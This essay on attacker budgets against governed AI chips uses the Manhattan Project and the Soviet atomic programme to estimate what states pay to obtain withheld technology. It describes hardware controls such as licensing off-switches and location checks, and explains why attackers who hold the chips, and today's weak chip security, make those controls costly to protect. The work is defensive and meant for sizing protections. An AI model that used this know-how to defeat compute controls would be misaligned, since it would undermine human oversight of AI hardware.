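# What states have spent to gain or copy strategic technology, as a guide to attacker budgets against governed AI chips

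## What an attacker budget is, and how past spending can inform it

An attacker budget is the money, people and time that a defender assumes an adversary will commit to defeating one protection. Designers of safes, banknotes and payment cards all work with such a figure, at least implicitly, because enough effort will defeat any physical protection. Designers of governed AI chips, which are AI processors with built-in controls on who may use them, where or for what, now need one too. What they have to build depends on whether the controls must survive an attack that costs a million dollars, a billion, or more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that security features already present on high-end chips could in principle stop companies that try to evade the rules. Stopping a hostile state, which can use specialised semiconductor laboratories, requires hardware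 that engineers have yet to develop.

No public record shows what a state would pay to break a governed AI chip, because chips with strong controls of this kind are not yet on the market. But states have a long record of paying to build, steal, copy or buy other strategic technologies, often while rivals tried to stop them. Their past spending can help estimate an attacker's budget, provided the reader knows what each figure measures.

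### The chips and their controls

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of control. A chip could sign a record of how much computing it has done, limit how many other chips it connects to, or prove its location by answering timed signals from servers at known places. Under offline licensing, a digital key would let a chip do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another key. A government could use these controls to find chips smuggled into a country under export controls, or to make them useless. Parties to an agreement on AI could use the same controls to check one another's compliance.

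Two published designs show what strong versions might look like. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks logic that the chip cannot work without. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip like Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) combines a supervising processor with a tamper-proof enclosure, and requires the device to resist attacks even by states.

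US lawmakers are considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced AI processors, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows for inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip itself. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last consent needed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has yet to pass the bill. A state would probably spend more to defeat a licensing control than a tracking rule, because defeating a licensing control would let it use the chip, which is worth more than concealing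 it.

### Why possession favours the attacker

Chip security normally protects a chip's owner from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the owner of a governed AI chip may be the attacker. A state with the chips in its own laboratory can work for as long as it likes, ruin samples while it learns, and buy more. Smuggling is one source of supply. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China.

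Present-day chips offer little resistance to physical attack. Ansari cites a RAND report which found that the H100's security features, meant for data centres where several customers share machines, do not protect the processor from such attacks. *BARE-AI* (2026), a scheme for protecting AI hardware against attacks that flip stored bits, leaves invasive physical attacks out of its threat model because they defeat all hardware that lacks tamper resistance. Even hardware security modules, which are built to guard cryptographic keys against attack, have a poor reputation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an interview with a hardware-security expert who said that researchers had managed to break the guarantees of every module they had got hold of, though this is one person's summary.

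Possessing the chips does not make the attack cheap, however. Petrie argues that having to disable most of several thousand circuits without damaging the logic beside them reverses the usual rule of computer security, in which the defender must win every time and the attacker only once. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor planted during design or manufacture.

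Both arguments depend on how the attacker's costs divide between finding a method, which happens once, and applying it, which may recur with every chip. Petrie aims to protect batches of 10,000 chips or more. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a method costs $200 million. If applying it costs $1,000 a chip, attacking 10,000 chips costs $210 million. At $1 million a chip, the attack costs $10.2 billion. Whether a state would pay the larger sum depends on the state and can't be determined from chip engineering.

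Tamper resistance means design features that make it slow or costly to disable a chip's controls by physical or electronic attack. O'Gara and colleagues call measures tamper-resistant if they raise the cost of tampering beyond some attackers' budgets, and tamper-proof if they put tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker. Calling a chip tamper-proof in this sense therefore requires first identifying the relevant attackers and estimating what they would spend.

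If designers overestimate an attacker's budget, the chips arrive late. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that developing tamper resistance against states takes 18 months to four years, and notes that the current standard for such equipment, FIPS 140-3, did not explicitly cover nation-state attackers. Ansari allows a further four years for new chips to spread widely enough to matter. Strong enclosures also make chips harder to cool and repair. If designers underestimate the budget, they may have to replace the chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

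### Where commercial reasoning may fail

Companies usually judge whether a protection is good enough by assuming that an attack happens if it earns more than it costs. A firm that would save $50 million by dodging a licence will not spend $80 million to dodge it, so a protection that costs $80 million to break is good enough. Ansari applies this test to companies and to well-funded groups outside government. Petrie mainly considers a similar attacker, a clandestine $1 billion project outside government, and treats an open attack by a state as the more ambitious case.

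For a state, the test can give the wrong answer. A government may want the technology for military power, or because it believes its survival depends on having it, and neither has a market price. It can also keep paying from taxes long after a company would have run out of investors. Comparing gain with cost still works in principle, but the defender can no longer estimate the gain from financial accounts.

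Ansari relies on detection to deter states. If tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspectors can find signs of cheating, a state may hold back even though it could afford the attack. This works only on a state that minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from earlier work by Aarne and others that runs from attackers who spend little and fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but in secret, to those who spend very heavily and do not care who knows. A government that has signed a treaty has something to lose if an inspector finds an opened chip, but one that runs chips smuggled past export controls has let no inspectors in, so the cost of the attack may be the main obstacle.

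### Four costs that are easy to confuse

"What it cost" can mean several things, as an invented example shows. A state wants to build a naval turbine that only foreign firms can make. With a licence from those firms, it could get the turbine into production for $600 million, including the fee, but their governments forbid the sale. The state therefore spends $150 million on stolen drawings, smuggled parts and the front companies that handle them, and $850 million on factories, staff and failed trials. Before it started, its cabinet had privately agreed to spend up to $3 billion.

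| Cost | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Programme cost | Everything the state spends to have the working technology, including factories and staff | $1,000 million |
| Acquisition cost | The part of programme cost that goes on foreign secrets, parts or machines | $150 million |
| Denial premium | The extra cost the state bears because others withhold the technology | $400 million ($1,000 million less $600 million) |
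| Willingness to pay | The most the state would spend on the goal before giving it up | $3,000 million |

The largest of these figures is twenty times the smallest, and a historian who finds one can easily mistake it for another. An intelligence service's accounts will show acquisition cost. A ministry's budget may show programme cost, or part of it. No ledger records the denial premium, because it depends on an estimate of what the technology would have cost on an open market. The premium is also a sum of money, so it leaves out any years the state lost. Willingness to pay may be known only to a few ministers and never written down.

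Willingness to pay is the figure that matters most to a chip designer, but an attacker budget has to be calculated from it. If the turbine makers had guarded their secrets better, the state would still have gone ahead as long as the total stayed within $3 billion. After spending $850 million on factories, staff and trials, it could have paid up to $2,150 million for the drawings and parts, about fourteen times what it did pay. A low acquisition cost in the past may therefore mean only that the secrets were badly guarded. The limit is lower if the state has a cheaper alternative. For example, if it could have developed its own drawings and parts for $700 million, it would have paid no more than that for foreign ones.

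### From spending to value

Outsiders cannot observe how much a state is willing to pay, but they can often find out what it spent and use that to infer the amount.

1. A state spent a sum X on a strategic goal.
2. Its leaders could have declined, so they valued the goal at X or more when they decided.
3. Another state with a similar goal, and the means to pay, may spend as much again.

Past spending gives a lower bound on what a state would have paid. An observer who learns that the turbine cost $1 billion can conclude that the state valued it at $1 billion at least, but cannot infer the $3 billion. Defenses designed to withstand an attacker who spends $1 billion may therefore be too weak.

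The inference can also set the floor too high. Leaders approve projects based on a forecast, and the final bill may be much larger. If the cabinet approved the turbine on a forecast of $400 million, its approval shows only that it valued the turbine at $400 million or more. Suppose that after spending the $400 million, the ministers learned that they needed another $600 million, and carried on. They could not recover the money already spent, so they were choosing between paying $600 million for a turbine and having no turbine. Carrying on shows that they valued it at $600 million or more, so the floor is still well below the $1 billion in the accounts.

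The choice of cases can also mislead. Historians write mostly about governments that paid for a technology and got it. Governments that considered the cost and declined leave few records, so a collection of famous programmes is likely to make states look more willing to spend than they are.

The goals may also not be comparable. A state that builds a weapon or an industry gets a capability that can last for decades, while one that breaks the controls on a batch of chips gets only the use of that batch. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of around three years. The state may also have other ways to get the same computing power.

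### Restating old sums

Past spending must be converted before it can be compared with a present-day budget. Economists commonly do this in three ways, and the results can differ enormously because each method measures something different.

A price index tracks the general rise in prices. Multiplying the old sum by that rise gives roughly what the same labour and materials would cost now. If the turbine programme dates from 1960 and prices have risen tenfold since, its $1 billion becomes $10 billion. This is the right way to estimate how much effort the state put in, but it is less reliable for equipment whose price has moved differently from the general level, as the price of computing has.

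Share of GDP, which is spending divided by the size of the economy that year, measures the burden on the state. Suppose the turbine programme spent its $1 billion evenly over five years, in an economy that produced $50 billion a year. The burden was then 0.4 per cent of GDP a year. A country with a $20 trillion economy that accepted the same burden for five years would spend $400 billion. That is forty times the $10 billion from the price index, which is what it would cost to repeat the old effort. Share of GDP therefore helps estimate what a state would be willing to pay, but is little guide to what a particular attack would cost.

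A market exchange rate may be a poor guide to what a foreign state's money buys at home. A purchasing-power comparison converts currencies according to the prices of similar goods and labour in each country. Suppose an engineer earns 20,000 crowns a year in one country, an equally good engineer earns $20,000 in the United States, and the market rate is four crowns to the dollar. A payroll of 100 million crowns is worth $25 million at the market rate, but it employs 5,000 engineers, who would cost $100 million in the United States. The purchasing-power figure shows how much work the state could command at home. The market rate is better for imported instruments or smuggled parts, because foreign sellers want foreign money. If a programme employs its own engineers and buys its instruments abroad, converting its spending requires the purchasing-power rate for the engineers and the market rate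 for the instruments. Where a government fixed its exchange rate by decree, as the Soviet Union did, the official rate may be wrong for either purpose.

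## The Manhattan Project: the price of being first

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1946 under the Army Corps of Engineers. By the end of 1945 it had cost $1.89 billion, not adjusted for inflation. This figure is more reliable than most for secret state projects because the government's own historians published the spending site by site.

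### Where the money went

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1942 nobody had useful amounts of either, and most of the project's money went to producing them. The figures below come from a breakdown by Brookings, a Washington research institute, based on the official history.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
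|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium; pilot reactor | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine and other supplies | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Other research, overhead, heavy water as a back-up for the reactors | $134 million | 7% |

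Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants, each using a different method. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, cost $512 million, more than any other plant in the project. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, cost $478 million, and the much smaller S-50 cost $16 million. Oak Ridge also had a pilot reactor for plutonium, according to the Nuclear Museum, while Hanford had the full-scale plant. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos dominates popular accounts, but it spent less than half of what Oak Ridge spent on headquarters and utilities alone.

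The historian Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the project's spending went on plants for making fissile material. The three enrichment plants and Hanford account for 74 per cent. Adding Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities, which mainly served the plants there, brings the share to 82 per cent.

The official historians also divided the spending into $1,382 million for "plant" and $508 million for "operations", without defining either term. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other start-up costs, and "operations" means the daily cost of labour and electricity. If he is right, 73 per cent of the money went on start-up costs. The share was 89 per cent at K-25 and 87 per cent at Hanford, but only half at Los Alamos.

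Most of the money therefore bought a production system that could go on making bombs. Brookings calculates an average of $5 billion, in 1996 dollars, for each of the first four devices, but that average overstates the cost of a fifth, which needed no new factories. Los Alamos, the Oak Ridge research laboratory and the separate research budget together took about 9 per cent of the total, so an outsider who costed only the research would have missed most of the spending.

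About 130,000 people took part in the project, by Wellerstein's count, or roughly one American in a thousand. Records suggest that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity, far less than the seventh that popular histories sometimes claim. The project's cost total leaves out some military spending, such as $76 million (in 1996 dollars) to modify 46 bombers and train their crews, but this is too little to change the total much.

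### One sum in several kinds of dollar

Historians' estimates of the project's cost in later dollars differ because they convert different sums and use different indexes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* starts from a slightly larger sum, $2.2 billion, because it counts spending through 1946.

| Method | Starting sum | Result |
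|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 1996 dollars | $1.89 billion | $21.6 billion |
| Congressional Research Service, GDP price index, 2008 dollars | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |
| Wellerstein, production-labour index, 2012 dollars | $1.89 billion | $30.1 billion |
| GDP price index extended to 2026 | $1.89 billion | about $28 billion |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | that year's spending | 0.4% |
| Share of US spending on the war | about $2 billion | about 0.7% |

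The 2026 figure extends the Congressional Research Service's conversion, which multiplies wartime dollars by ten to get 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the multiplier is now about 15, and $1.89 billion becomes about $28 billion.

The choice of index matters as much as the choice of year. Brookings multiplies by 11.4 to reach 1996 dollars, while the Congressional Research Service multiplies by only ten to reach 2008 dollars, although prices rose in the twelve years between. Wellerstein multiplies by 16 to reach 2012 dollars, using an index of production-line labour because most of the work was construction. Pay has risen faster than prices since the 1940s, so a labour index gives a larger figure than a price index, and updating his figure to 2026 would probably take it above $40 billion. In an earlier article, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Wellerstein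 gave a range of $20 billion to $40 billion and argued against using consumer prices because atomic bombs are not consumer goods.

Scaling the project's cost by its share of GDP gives a far bigger figure than adjusting for prices. At its peak the project took 0.4 per cent of GDP in a single year, which would be $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's today. That is more than four times the $28 billion that the price index gives for the whole programme. Real output has grown enormously since 1945, so the same effort would be a much smaller burden now. The peak year is uncertain, as Brookings names 1944 and the Congressional Research Service 1946. But the Congressional Research Service also puts the project at 1 per cent of federal spending in its peak year. If that was also 0.4 per cent of GDP, the government was spending around 40 per cent of GDP, which fits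 the war years better than 1946.

The project was small compared with the war. The nuclear historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's 2013 article, cites a Pentagon figure of $288 billion for the whole American war effort. Brookings's figures put the project at nearly the same share of war spending, and Brookings estimates that the country spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. Soon after the bombings, Time's *atomic age tomorrow* called the $2 billion "small potatoes", equal to about two weeks of war spending.

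### What leaders expected to pay

The officials who approved the project in 1941 and 1942 had no forecast anywhere near $2 billion. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a plant for separating uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million and that the other costs of producing bombs would be around $30 million. It called these estimates very rough. A month later Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, expected the research and pilot plants to cost $4 million or $5 million, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

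By June 1942 Bush was proposing an $85 million plan that included several kinds of plant. The physicist Reed, who has studied the original documents, describes a copy of Bush's covering letter on which President Roosevelt wrote "OK" and his initials. The Congressional Research Service treats $148 million for 1942 to 1944 as the original estimate.

The main commitment came in December 1942. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, put the entire programme, including operating costs, at about $400 million. The Army had already made $85 million available, and he asked for $315 million more. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's history, gives the amount as $500 million, but the sums in Bush's report add up to $400 million. The project eventually cost 4.7 times his estimate.

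Bush also estimated the costs of the main plants separately, so his figures can be compared with what the government had spent on plant by the end of 1945.

| Plant | Estimate, December 1942 | Plant cost to end of 1945 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $150 million | $458 million | 3.1 |
| Plutonium (Hanford) | $100 million | $340 million | 3.4 |
| Electromagnetic (Y-12) | $10 million | $301 million | 30 |
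| Heavy water | $20 million | $16 million | 0.8 |

Y-12's cost rose thirtyfold mostly because the plan changed. Bush had priced a small plant and warned that it would probably grow during construction. K-25 and Hanford are better evidence of how badly good engineers can underestimate the cost of an untried process, since both were planned as full-scale plants from the start and both cost more than three times the forecast. Only heavy water stayed within its estimate, and it was also the only item for which a production plant was already being built. Operations alone cost $508 million, more than Bush had allowed for the whole programme.

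### Why the bill grew

Part of the increase came from new science. Between June and December 1942, physicists raised their estimate of how much fissile material a bomb would need, which meant larger plants.

A more expensive problem was that nobody knew which method of making the material would work. In June Bush had hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months. By December he had dropped only one, and he thought it unsafe to drop another. The government therefore paid for several methods at once, as insurance against choosing one that failed. With hindsight, it could have relied on plutonium from Hanford and saved the $1 billion it spent on the three enrichment plants, which was 53 per cent of the total. But the engineers who reviewed the project in late 1942 thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success. If Bush had had to choose one method, he might well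 have chosen the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, which cost more than Hanford. A state that already knew which method worked would not need to pay for the others.

Haste raised the cost further. In March 1942, Roosevelt told Bush that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). Bush therefore planned to start designing the full diffusion plant before engineers had finished a ten-stage trial version. According to *The Manhattan Project*, managers froze designs before the research was complete, knowing that later findings would force changes. They also skipped the pilot-plant stage, which led to shutdowns and extensive troubleshooting during trial runs of the production plants.

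Speed took precedence over economy to the end. After the first test explosion in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from one finished bomb into several bombs of a more efficient type. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because it would take time.

The project also drew heavily on a war economy already short of resources. Bush asked for the highest priority for materials, equipment and staff, and warned that without it nobody could predict when production would begin. Priority brought supplies quickly, but other war programmes had to go without them, and the project's accounts do not include that loss. The Army also had to attract workers to remote sites chosen for secrecy and safety, and build roads and housing for them. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, put the workforce at 120,000 and mentioned a good deal of trouble recruiting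 it. The accounts do not separate the cost of haste or priority, so it is impossible to say how much a slower peacetime project would have saved.

### Estimate, final bill and willingness to pay

Roosevelt approved $400 million, and his government spent $1.89 billion. Neither figure is a direct measure of what the bomb was worth to him.

The $400 million estimate, about $6 billion in 2026 dollars on the GDP price index, is the safer lower bound. Roosevelt was probably ready to pay more, because Bush had told him in the same report that too many factors were unknown to estimate the cost "even approximately". Anyone who approves a project on those terms accepts that it may cost several times the forecast.

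The final bill is less straightforward, because the government reached it in instalments and no one ever asked Roosevelt to approve it as a single sum. In February 1945 Patterson, the under secretary of war, told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion. It spent nearly $700 million more by the end of the year, some of it after Japan had surrendered. Officials who chose to continue in February were weighing only the remaining cost, so their decision does not show that they would have agreed to $1.89 billion at the outset.

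The final cost is still more useful to a defender than the forecast. A state attacking an unfamiliar protection will also start with a forecast, which may likewise be too low by a factor of three or more. If its leaders react as Roosevelt's administration did, they will keep paying. The protection may then fail to deter them even if defeating it costs more than they would knowingly have approved, because they learn the true cost only after paying most of it.

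No one knows how much more the Americans would have spent, but the expense does not seem to have come close to stopping them. Bush considered giving up only because of delay. He wrote that if the project could not get top priority, the lost time might make it inadvisable to continue with a weapon meant for the current war.

A handful of officials decided how much to spend on the project, and secrecy protected their decisions from members of Congress who might have set a lower limit. To preserve that secrecy, Bush had advised Roosevelt against defending the request before an appropriations committee, and the War Department drew on general funds for engineering and war production. In February 1944 congressional leaders, who knew almost nothing about the project, gave the department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". A year later, Patterson described rumours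 of waste and a congressman named Engel who threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and hoped that this would satisfy him for the time being.

Those officials were also paying to beat a rival whose progress they could not observe. Bush thought that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, though he conceded that such comparisons were nearly pure speculation. Wellerstein explains that German scientists never came close to the industrial stage that took most of the American money. The leaders' belief about Germany drove the spending, so a defender who knows that a hostile state has little to fear may still underestimate its budget if that state's leaders think otherwise.

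The Manhattan Project has a large limitation as a guide to attacker budgets because nobody was withholding the technology from the United States. Bush reported that the country had enough uranium ore under its control, British scientists were sharing their research, and leading American companies built the plants. The denial premium, the extra cost of obtaining a technology that others withhold, was therefore close to zero. The $1.89 billion paid for solving scientific and engineering problems for the first time, in a hurry and in fear of a rival. An attacker facing a governed chip has to overcome a designer who is trying to make the work harder. The Soviet Union, the next state to build the bomb, did face efforts to withhold the technology, but its spies had already given it much of what the Americans had paid to learn.

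## The Soviet bomb: cheap secrets and costly factories

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Spies had supplied the American design it followed for almost nothing, but the Soviet state had to build an industry to make the plutonium, using prisoners for much of the construction. An attacker budget based only on the cost of the spying would be far too low.

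### From a small laboratory to a crash programme

In September 1942, with German troops in Stalingrad, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the founding of Laboratory No. 2, the Moscow institute that did the work, to 12 April 1943. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed it, and in 1944 it had about 100 staff, including support workers. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports 74 employees at the end of April 1944, including 25 scientists.

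Stalin expanded the programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He signed an order creating a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, whose commissariat ran the security police and the prison camps. The order also put Beria in charge of all atomic intelligence abroad. A new body with the powers of a ministry, the First Chief Directorate, took over the laboratories, mines and plants.

Kurchatov's team started the F-1 research reactor on 25 December 1946. The first production reactor, at the closed city of Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals, reached full power in June 1948. It broke down several times, and engineers shut it down from January to late March 1949 for major repairs. A chemical plant nearby separated plutonium from the reactor's used uranium. In early August 1949, a third plant finished the plutonium hemispheres for the bomb.

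The Soviet programme took 48 months from Stalin's order. The American one took about 31 months from Roosevelt's approval of the full programme in December 1942 to the first test. The Soviet Union therefore took about half as long again to get the same weapon, even though it started with American secrets. The Americans had an easier task in some respects, since the war had not damaged their factories and they could buy rich uranium ore.

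### What the West tried to withhold

The denial effort began as wartime secrecy. The Manhattan Project told most of its workers only what their jobs required, and American and British physicists stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals no longer carried articles on fission, concluded that weapons work had begun, and wrote to Stalin. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific espionage, drew the same conclusion from the silence and told his officers abroad to find the laboratories.

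Then, in August 1945, the US government published much of the outline itself in the Smyth Report. General Groves had authorised the report as a guide to what the project's scientists could reveal, according to *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish's account of a 1996 reunion of Soviet bomb veterans. The Soviets had a translation by the end of the year. Shamberg credits the report with their choice of gaseous diffusion as the main method of enriching uranium. So they learned from an official publication which methods had worked, one of the most valuable facts about an expensive technology.

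Congress tightened the rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the government from sharing atomic information even with Britain. By then the Soviets already had the most important secret. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, later wrote that they had received a fairly detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in the second half of 1945.

The third part of the denial effort was a joint trust that the United States and Britain set up in 1944 to buy up the world's uranium, mainly from the Belgian Congo. The encyclopaedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project* describes the result as a monopoly on the global market. In 1945 the Soviet Union had about five tonnes of uranium and few known deposits. Reed and Kramish explain that this shortage led Americans to believe a Soviet bomb was decades away.

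The plan failed because the Soviets got uranium from two sources outside the market. The first was German stock, which Soviet search teams found in 1945. Shamberg puts it at about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds. Reed and Kramish give 45 tonnes of uranium and say that it saved perhaps a year, because Kurchatov could start building F-1 at once. The second was the mines of East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland, as shown by production figures that Shamberg reproduces.

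| Year | Uranium from Soviet Central Asia (tonnes) | Uranium from Eastern Europe (tonnes) | Eastern Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

The Anglo-American purchases therefore created extra work for the Soviet Union more than they delayed it. Its own ore was very poor. In 1949 the Central Asian mines processed 407,500 tonnes of ore to get 200 tonnes of uranium, or about 2,000 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium. The Congolese ore was many times richer. In the early years donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore down from the Pamir mountains, and more than 250 survey teams searched the country for new deposits. Probably only part of this digging belongs to the denial premium, since Stalin would hardly have let his arsenal depend on imports even if the West had allowed them.

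### What the spies cost

Only a few people supplied the most important material. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who became a British subject, approached the Soviet embassy in London in 1941. He moved to the United States in 1944, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, and passed on its design. He returned to Britain in 1946 and kept supplying information until 1949. Restricting staff to the information their jobs required did little to stop him, because his own job gave him the knowledge he passed on. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered separately in 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, supplied sketches of parts of the bomb through the network of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

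The spies worked mostly from conviction. Shamberg writes that Soviet officers offered Fuchs money many times and that he always refused, but Fuchs told British investigators that he had once accepted £100. Greenglass testified in 1951 that a courier had paid him $500 during the war. There is no sign that Hall received any significant payment. Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled technical intelligence in London during the war, told the 1996 reunion that recruiters had appealed to ideology, and he too said that Fuchs had worked unpaid.

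In July 1943 Kurchatov reported that he had studied 237 documents the Soviet Union had received from the United States, including 29 on gaseous diffusion, 29 on uranium-graphite reactors and 55 on the chemistry of uranium.

No published account gives the running costs of officers, couriers and safe houses, but they were probably small compared with the cost of the programme. If, for illustration, Soviet intelligence kept 100 people on atomic work for eight years at $10,000 a year each, the total would be $8 million, about 0.4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. The state was much more generous to the scientists at home. In *Премирование за научные работы по специальным заданиям правительства*, a study of the programme's bonuses, Kozlov (2024) finds that the government set aside 16.47 million roubles for prizes after the test, or about $3 million at the official exchange rate. It awarded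 Kurchatov and Khariton a million roubles each.

Using the secrets cost more than obtaining them. Kurchatov feared that the documents might be a fabrication meant to mislead Soviet science, so his colleagues had to test the information in them. Khariton recalled that confirming the American design took many experiments and calculations. Soviet secrecy added to the work, because only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew that the bomb followed an American model. The other designers received general instructions and had to justify each choice themselves. They learned that the design was American only in the 1990s.

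The Soviet Union also acquired people, and by the end of 1948 it had about 300 German specialists and skilled workers in the country, many of them at two institutes in former sanatoriums on the Black Sea. The authorities had them work on materials and enrichment but kept them away from bomb design. Nikolaus Riehl, who helped to organise the production of pure uranium metal, received 700,000 roubles and the country's highest civilian honour. Experts like Riehl could bring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not convey. The spies' reports were weakest in this area. Barkovsky said that although his service had connections at Hanford and Oak Ridge, it was virtually impossible to steal the details of reprocessing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication.

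### What the factories cost

No reliable rouble total exists for the years up to the test, largely because of how the state paid for the work. Artemov (2019), in *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте*, explains that builders could start atomic plants without approved designs or estimates. The money came from a budget line called "special expenditure", set according to actual need, and planners only told the finance ministry how much to reserve.

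Other ministries also bore costs that would not appear in the atomic project's accounts. According to Artemov's *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта* (2020), the motor industry ministry had already spent 60 million roubles on a car factory under construction in Novosibirsk when the Special Committee decided, in September 1948, to take the site for a uranium metal plant. The committee did not tell the ministry in advance and gave it a month to hand over the site and buildings.

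The best financial figures date from after the test. In October 1949 the government adopted a plan to produce 153 bombs by the end of 1954 and allotted 20 billion roubles for construction and equipment. A year later it raised the sum to 27 billion, and actual spending was higher. At the official rate of four roubles to the dollar, 27 billion roubles was nearly $7 billion, though that rate is a poor guide to what the money bought.

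Share of national output is a more informative measure. Artemov calculates that in the early 1950s the atomic directorates received up to 4 per cent of all capital investment by Soviet ministries and agencies. If investment was 15 to 20 per cent of national output, atomic construction alone took 0.6 to 0.8 per cent, while the whole Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US output in its peak year. The Soviet burden was therefore probably heavier, even without counting operating costs, and it lasted longer.

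Artemov's workforce figures are for the same period.

| Group, early 1950s | People |
|---|---|
| Staff of the atomic directorates' own plants and institutes | 145,000 |
| Uranium mines and mills in Eastern Europe | 190,000 |
| The interior ministry's industrial construction agency | 260,000 |
| Total | 595,000 |

The total is more than four times the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers, and it leaves out most of the suppliers. It is also higher than the first bomb required, because by then the Soviet Union was building an arsenal, and some of the construction workers may have been on other projects. A CIA estimate from 1950, closer to the test, put the workforce at 330,000 to 460,000, most of them in mining. About 45,000 people were building the plutonium complex at Chelyabinsk-40 in 1947 and 1948.

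Prisoners and other forced labourers at first made up more than half of the construction workers in the Soviet Union. They were cheap but, according to Artemov, reliable only at simple jobs such as digging foundations and laying roads, and managers gradually replaced them with military builders. At the Urals site of the diffusion plant, a prisoner who far exceeded his daily quota could have the day counted as three days of his sentence. At Chelyabinsk-40, according to Reed and Kramish, prisoners whose terms ended were given longer ones and sent to Siberia so that they could not reveal the site.

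The bomb program also harmed its plutonium workers. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who joined the complex in 1948, described typical radiation doses of 100 rad a year, dozens of times what safety rules now allow. She brushed plutonium dust from the rafters to recover it, without a mask or gloves. The state saved money and time by leaving workers unprotected, so even a complete set of accounts would understate the bomb's toll on the country.

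Sokhina's plant also showed how little the documents could help with production. Soviet chemists had designed a process to purify plutonium by a factor of a million, but it achieved a factor of only 860, and they had to redevelop the whole system. Only 40 per cent of the plutonium metal survived fabrication.

The Soviet leaders planned three large complexes at once to make bomb material, one each for plutonium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. They knew that all three methods had worked in America, and might have been expected to pay for only one. But according to Artemov, they did not know what each would cost to run or how well Soviet industry would cope with it, and they intended to find out by building all three.

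The diffusion plant was meant to operate in 1949 with 6,260 separating machines. But machines broke down, the uranium gas decomposed inside them, and the plant produced almost no highly enriched uranium. German specialists inspected it and could not suggest a fix. Beria gave the managers three months to fix the plant and threatened them with prison if they failed. Even after engineers replaced motors and added machines, the plant could enrich uranium to only 75 per cent, while the bomb needed 94 per cent. Electromagnetic equipment completed the enrichment in time for a test in 1951. The electromagnetic complex was so expensive to run that the government later closed it and gave the buildings to a bomb factory.

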